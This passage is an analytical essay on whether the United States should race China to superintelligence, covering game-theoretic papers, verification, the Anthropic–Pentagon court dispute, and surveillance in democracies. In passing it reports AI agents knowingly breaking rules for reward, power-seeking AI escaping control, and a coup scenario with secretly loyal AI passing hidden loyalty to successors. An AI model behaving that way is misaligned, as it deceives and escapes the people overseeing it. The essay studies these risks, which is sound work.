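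The second danger is war. A race would speed up the automation of military decisions and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI capability is harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each country could believe it was stronger and expect to win. If one seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack to prevent it. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would add to the tension over an island that the two countries might fight over anyway.

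Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The danger of war would probably be greatest if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

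The third danger is that people could lose control of the AI, whichever country built it. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such a system could seek power and fail to get it, so the survey result is not a forecast of catastrophe. As evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

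In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain how racing would undermine safety research. A developer is safe as long as its AI's abilities stay within the range it knows how to control. Tests can indicate that the next model will exceed that range, but this helps only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race has strong reasons not to. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.

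Solving the technical problem of making AI obedient would not remove every danger. Someone could use an obedient AI to seize power, a rival could start a war to prevent that, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they lost control without any AI disobeying. Laws and treaties might help, but they take time to debate and negotiate, and faster AI research doesn't speed that up much.

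Supporters of racing reasonably reply that scientists may need advanced AI to learn how to control it, and that advanced AI could do some of the safety research itself. If so, slowing AI down would also slow that research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could be true, so their argument depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race, which are that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that racing is self-defeating under these assumptions.

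If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but its data centres, electricity use and researchers would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. The United States also gains no lasting lead if Chinese spies can steal the work, while keeping them out gives China more reason to attack.

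If AGI would give one country a decisive advantage, it would also be harder to control. Gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability. Such a leap would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. If the AI could defeat any army, losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing a war.

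Finally, whoever controlled such an AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. A president, a general or a company could use it to carry out a coup, and a secret crash programme would leave Congress and the public little chance to set limits beforehand. This danger lowers the value of winning. If it reduces the value of a safe American win from 1 to 0.8 in the illustration with *e* at 0.5 and a rival's risk of 20%, the highest acceptable risk falls from 60% to 50%.

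Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

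With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth 3, the country would need to be more than 50% sure. Katzke and Futerman chose 10 because they think a race would be extremely dangerous, and someone who considers superintelligence fairly easy to control would choose a lower number.

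They also describe how a rational government might race anyway. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese success as bad as losing control (*e* = 1), they will race. But suppose they also gave a Chinese project a 10% risk of losing control, and valued a world without superintelligence as highly as a safe American win. Then they would do better to hold back if they considered a Chinese success less than about 44% as bad as losing control (*e* < 0.44).

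### The risk of holding back alone

The most serious objection to restraint is that China might not reciprocate. American public models are only about three months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month American pause could give China the lead. The United States might lose less ground than that suggests, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy during a pause. But a government that believed the lead would bring a decisive advantage would not want to rely on that.

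Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, a certainty they think is unrealistic. In the third of their tables setting out the choice, a country's payoff is 3 if neither side races or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the rival races. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, since it makes no difference if the rival holds back and helps if the rival races, so on those numbers alone a cautious government would race.

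Their argument depends on their further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If China were certain to race whenever the United States did, racing would be worth 1 to the United States, and holding back would be worth more as long as the chance of China racing anyway was below two-thirds. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the case for unilateral restraint still depends on how much influence Washington has over Beijing's choice.

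A country could also take a middle course and share its safety research without slowing down. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The United States would lose little of its lead by sharing safety research, unless the same methods also made Chinese AI more capable. Sharing might also help a dictator, who needs AI that reliably obeys him.

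### Using a lead to buy time

Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use some of it for extra safety work. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, which reflects how much it fears its rivals, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.25 allows half of full safety and a lead of 0.5 allows all of it. When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.5 allows only half. A country that fears its rival more therefore needs a larger lead before it feels able to be careful.

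But in the model the lead comes from greater capability. A country that gets ahead by cutting precautions has already given up some of the safety it wanted the lead for, and a three-month lead would leave little time to make up for that. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and that an American government would then use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety. The government made Anthropic withdraw its best models in June, which showed that it is willing to interrupt an American company but did not show that safety was the reason.

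### Checking an agreement

If neither country trusts the other, an agreement to hold back needs a way to catch cheating. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They rely on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to prove that a country is complying without learning its military secrets, which is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't part of everyday life.

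Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence projects to meet both conditions. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now. The companies that want to build AGI also sell AI to the public, and they can use the same kinds of chips and buildings for both. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, which companies and armies would want to keep secret. As algorithms and chips improve, a forbidden project could also use smaller data centres, a danger Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote.

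*IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact that would rely less on trust. The lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the other country can start racing again. When the reward for being first is high, such a pact works only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small. A country just behind presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up, while one far behind can't convincingly threaten to resume. China, about three months behind, may be too close to accept.

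Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using threats instead. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a country would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. It would start with covert action and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Neither Schmidt, who chaired the NSCAI, nor Wang is an obvious opponent of competing with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might slow a race for a while. But if both countries learned to protect their projects from hackers, only bombing would be left, and a government might bomb a data centre because of a mistaken report.

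### What each side has to assume

Supporters of an American sprint have to assume that AGI is achievable fairly soon, that it would give the first country to control it a decisive advantage, and that China is likely to race whatever the United States does. They also have to assume that the winner will stay in control of its AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* identifies this last assumption as the main difference between people who expect the winner to dominate the world and people who expect superintelligence to wipe everyone out. Both groups expect AI to progress rapidly and become enormously powerful.

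Opponents can accept the first two assumptions, as Katzke and Futerman do. But opponents then need to show that racing adds a lot of danger, that China's choice depends partly on America's, and that each country could detect cheating in time. Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on leaders understanding the danger. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may not take superintelligence seriously. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also leave governments with no reason to hold back, and their companies could keep racing for ordinary profit.

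*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leonard Dung co-wrote that paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than if separate groups had written them.

The case for unilateral restraint depends most on an assumption about how China would respond, and the best evidence comes from chips. China responded to American export controls by putting even more effort into making its own chips, and it might well respond to an American AGI programme in the same way. The evidence that American restraint would lead China to hold back is much weaker, because China already aimed to lead the world in AI before the controls.

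## The same tools in the United States and Britain

People who want the United States to win a race to AGI usually trust American institutions to control what an American government does with it. American and British authorities already use several of the tools that make people worry about China, which provides some evidence on whether that trust is justified. In February 2026 the American government also tried to cut off an AI company that refused to drop its contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans.

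### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and the company won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. That autumn, Pentagon officials told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, based on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

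The word "lawful" matters because American law allows a good deal of surveillance. Police generally need a warrant to get weeks of a person's location records from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. Human analysts could study only a small part of this data, but a language model could help compile profiles of millions of people. Anthropic believed that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also considered Claude too unreliable to run lethal weapons by itself.

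Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier should hold "veto power" over the armed forces. The objection is serious because Americans elect the president and Congress but not the head of an AI company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also said Anthropic expected officers to call it in real time if they wanted an exception to one of the limits. An army would not want to depend on such a call during a battle. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

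On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would declare the company a risk to the military supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei refused two days later. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had just called Anthropic hostile in an official memo, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

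### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and it got opposite results. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

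A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The two rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, however good its reasons.

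Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress's own words described different threats. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that Congress had wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

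The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without trouble from the Pentagon, which acted only when the negotiations failed. This explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Trump ordered civilian agencies to stop using it or why Hegseth tried to keep contractors from buying it for non-military work. The Washington ruling did not cover those broader measures.

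For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

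### Which limits held

Anthropic did not give in on its terms. But Lin's order describes them as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude or block a forbidden use. The Washington judges gave more weight to cases in which Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic later resolved these, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

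The Pentagon can also buy from other companies. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon has accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it rejected from another supplier. It is unclear how these terms fit with Hegseth's January 2026 order that every AI contract must allow any lawful use. Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but OpenAI is a rival and had just announced its own Pentagon deal.

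Judge Lin had already suspended the broadest penalties by late March, but on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the narrower designation because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Judges often defer to the government in wartime, and a government that describes AI development as a contest for national survival gives them a reason to defer in peacetime too.

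The race with China can also be an argument for limits. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's global edge in AI.

### Data and immigration enforcement

The Pentagon dispute was about which uses of Claude were permitted, and Lin's account of the facts describes no instance of the military using it for mass surveillance. Immigration enforcement provides better evidence of how American agencies use data about people in the country.

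In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps officials choose whom to deport, manage each case and track people who leave the country voluntarily. ICE also asked the tax authority for the addresses of nearly 1.3 million people and received about 47,000 that summer. A federal judge blocked the arrangement in November.

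Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns on the understanding that the information would stay confidential. Sania and colleagues found similar reuse of official records in Xinjiang and Moscow, where police search data that other offices collected for ordinary administration.

Number-plate cameras provide a way around another legal limit. The company Flock Safety operates in more than 6,000 American cities, and businesses, residents' associations and private citizens own much of the data. Some states restrict what their police may share with federal agencies. Sania and colleagues report that informal agreements between private owners and law enforcement officials help federal agencies avoid these restrictions. Police must record a reason for each search, but the reasons they give are often too vague to be of any use to an auditor. Some national police databases connected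 to the cameras are also out of date, so officers may stop the wrong driver.

None of this is comparable to the mass detention of Uyghurs. ICE can legally deport people who have no right to stay, and many of them can argue their case before an immigration judge. But immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so they are less independent than the judges who heard Anthropic's case.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

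British police use live facial recognition mainly from vans. A camera films people as they walk past, software compares each face with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone who appears to match. Police say they immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match. Sania and colleagues count 13 forces that use the vans.

London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned just over 3 million faces, received about 2,000 alerts and made 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were wrong, which is roughly 1 in 300,000 faces or 1 in 200 alerts. The second figure is more useful for judging whether police should trust an alert. Eight of the ten people wrongly identified were Black, though ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably. In earlier London trials, University of Essex researchers could confirm only eight of 42 matches, so facial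 recognition has become much more accurate.

Accuracy also depends on how police set the software. If they require a closer match before it raises an alert, they will stop fewer innocent people but miss more wanted ones. Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported in 2023 that the software correctly picked out 89% of the people on a test watchlist at the setting police used. At settings that allowed looser matches, it misidentified Black people more often than others. More accurate software would be better at finding protesters as well as burglars, so the main protection against political misuse is control over who goes on the watchlist.

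The courts have imposed some limits on police use of facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was shopping and again at a protest. The judges found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where to place the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. South Wales Police improved its policies after the ruling and later resumed using the technology, which continued to spread.

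Parliament has not passed a dedicated law on live facial recognition, so police have relied on common-law powers and general laws about human rights, data protection and equality. Sania and colleagues describe a patchwork of recommendations under which operators have wide discretion and procedures vary between deployments. The Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework in December 2025. In January 2026, before the consultation had closed, ministers announced plans to increase the number of vans from ten to 50. The European Union, by contrast, bans police from using live facial recognition in public except for a short list of serious purposes.

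### Six systems compared

In a June 2026 paper, Sania and colleagues compared the British vans and Flock's cameras with four other systems. They used audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and press investigations to follow each system through ten stages, from original idea to current state. At each stage they looked for features that support any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they have done anything.

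| System | Purpose | Problem reported | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Recording number plates | Vague reasons for searches | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans, Britain | Finding wanted people | Wide discretion for operators | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | More wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants | The city dismantled it |
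| Lavender, used by Israel in Gaza | Choosing military targets | 10% error rate, and checks that took 20 seconds | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Sfera, Moscow | Metro payments by face | Police detained 141 people over protests | Expanding |
| IJOP, Xinjiang | Flagging people for police | Arbitrary signs of suspicion | Expanding |

The researchers expected the harmful features to differ a lot between democracies and autocracies but found no clear pattern. They conclude that authoritarian uses of AI depend on the choices of developers, officials and users, and do not require highly capable models. They also argue that a fragmented system such as Flock's can be as hard to control as a centralised one, because the company, the police and the cameras' owners can each treat abuse as someone else's responsibility.

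Six systems are enough to show that democracies use tools with these features, but not how often they do so or how the harm compares. The researchers chose systems with plenty of public information in English and left the safeguards that might prevent abuse for later work. This is a large omission, because those safeguards are the main difference that people who want democracies to lead can cite. The paper still contains some evidence of that difference. Amsterdam's government is the only one confirmed to have dismantled a system, which it did after a series of bias audits. The researchers also found much less information about oversight in Russia and China, and about Lavender, than about the other systems.

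### The defence of democratic leadership

Supporters of a democratic lead can accept that democracies sometimes misuse these tools and still argue that people in a democracy find out about misuse and have some power to stop it, though this may take years. Anthropic refused a demand from the US military, said so publicly, sued the government and won in one court. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side, as did retired military officers and 149 former judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Bridges took a police force to court and won. Journalists can investigate number-plate searches, and voters can remove a government that defends the searches. Under a dictatorship, victims may never get the chance to have an abuse corrected. In Xinjiang, neither courts nor prosecutors seem to have taken part in deciding whom to detain.

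This is a strong reason to prefer democratic government, but weaker evidence that the same limits would hold against much more powerful AI. These limits often worked only after the harm was done. South Wales Police had used facial recognition for about three years before Bridges won his appeal, and ICE officers who have seen an address can still remember it after a court order. The limits also protect some people better than others, since a large company can pay for two lawsuits at once while a person facing deportation often has no lawyer. Lin upheld Anthropic's right to criticise the government, but her ruling gave Americans no new protection against AI surveillance.

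### Seizing power within a democracy

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a democracy from within. As with a dictator's robot police, using AI would leave fewer people who could refuse to take part or warn others. In a hypothetical example, a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI cuts the number of people to 20, that chance rises to 82%.

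Davidson and his colleagues describe three main dangers:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train an AI to serve a hidden master. If that AI helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could control AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

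Katzke and Futerman warn that a secret crash programme could end in a coup, and their warning applies to all three. Such a programme would put the best AI under a single chain of command leading to the president, and haste would leave less time to search for hidden loyalties. A president could also present emergency powers as necessary to beat China.

But one project may be easier to protect from spies than several, and an official project would have to answer to Congress at least to some extent. The heads of private AI companies could also try to seize power, a danger that Davidson and his colleagues take seriously. Their argument also depends on AI that can replace most of the people a coup needs, including those who would use force.

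One of their remedies is to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. The Washington ruling could make this harder, because Katsas accepted that a company creates a supply chain risk when it trains a model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers authorised. A court might well decide differently if the model refused a plainly illegal order. But people attempting a coup usually claim that their orders are legal, and a company that disagreed could lose its government business long before a court decided who was right.

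### Who leads and what limits them

It still matters who leads, because American and British courts cannot restrain Beijing, and a country that China threatened would be safer if China did not have the strongest AI. Someone who believes that superintelligence would let its first owner dominate the world may consider this decisive. But that person also has the most reason to want firm limits on the American government before it has superintelligence, because afterwards there might be nobody strong enough to impose them.

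The argument for a democratic lead should therefore depend at least as much on those limits as on the lead. A government that weakens its courts, inspectors or privacy laws to move faster gives up part of what made its victory preferable. Allies could write such limits into their agreements, but the Technology Prosperity Deal does not mention surveillance.

Contract terms are a poor substitute for law, since the Pentagon can replace a supplier that insists on them. Hegseth says the military may do whatever is lawful, and Congress decides what is lawful. Congress could restrict the use of AI to analyse Americans' data, require a human decision before a weapon kills, and give cleared inspectors access to any secret AI programme. With all three rules in place, American companies could still train models just as powerful.
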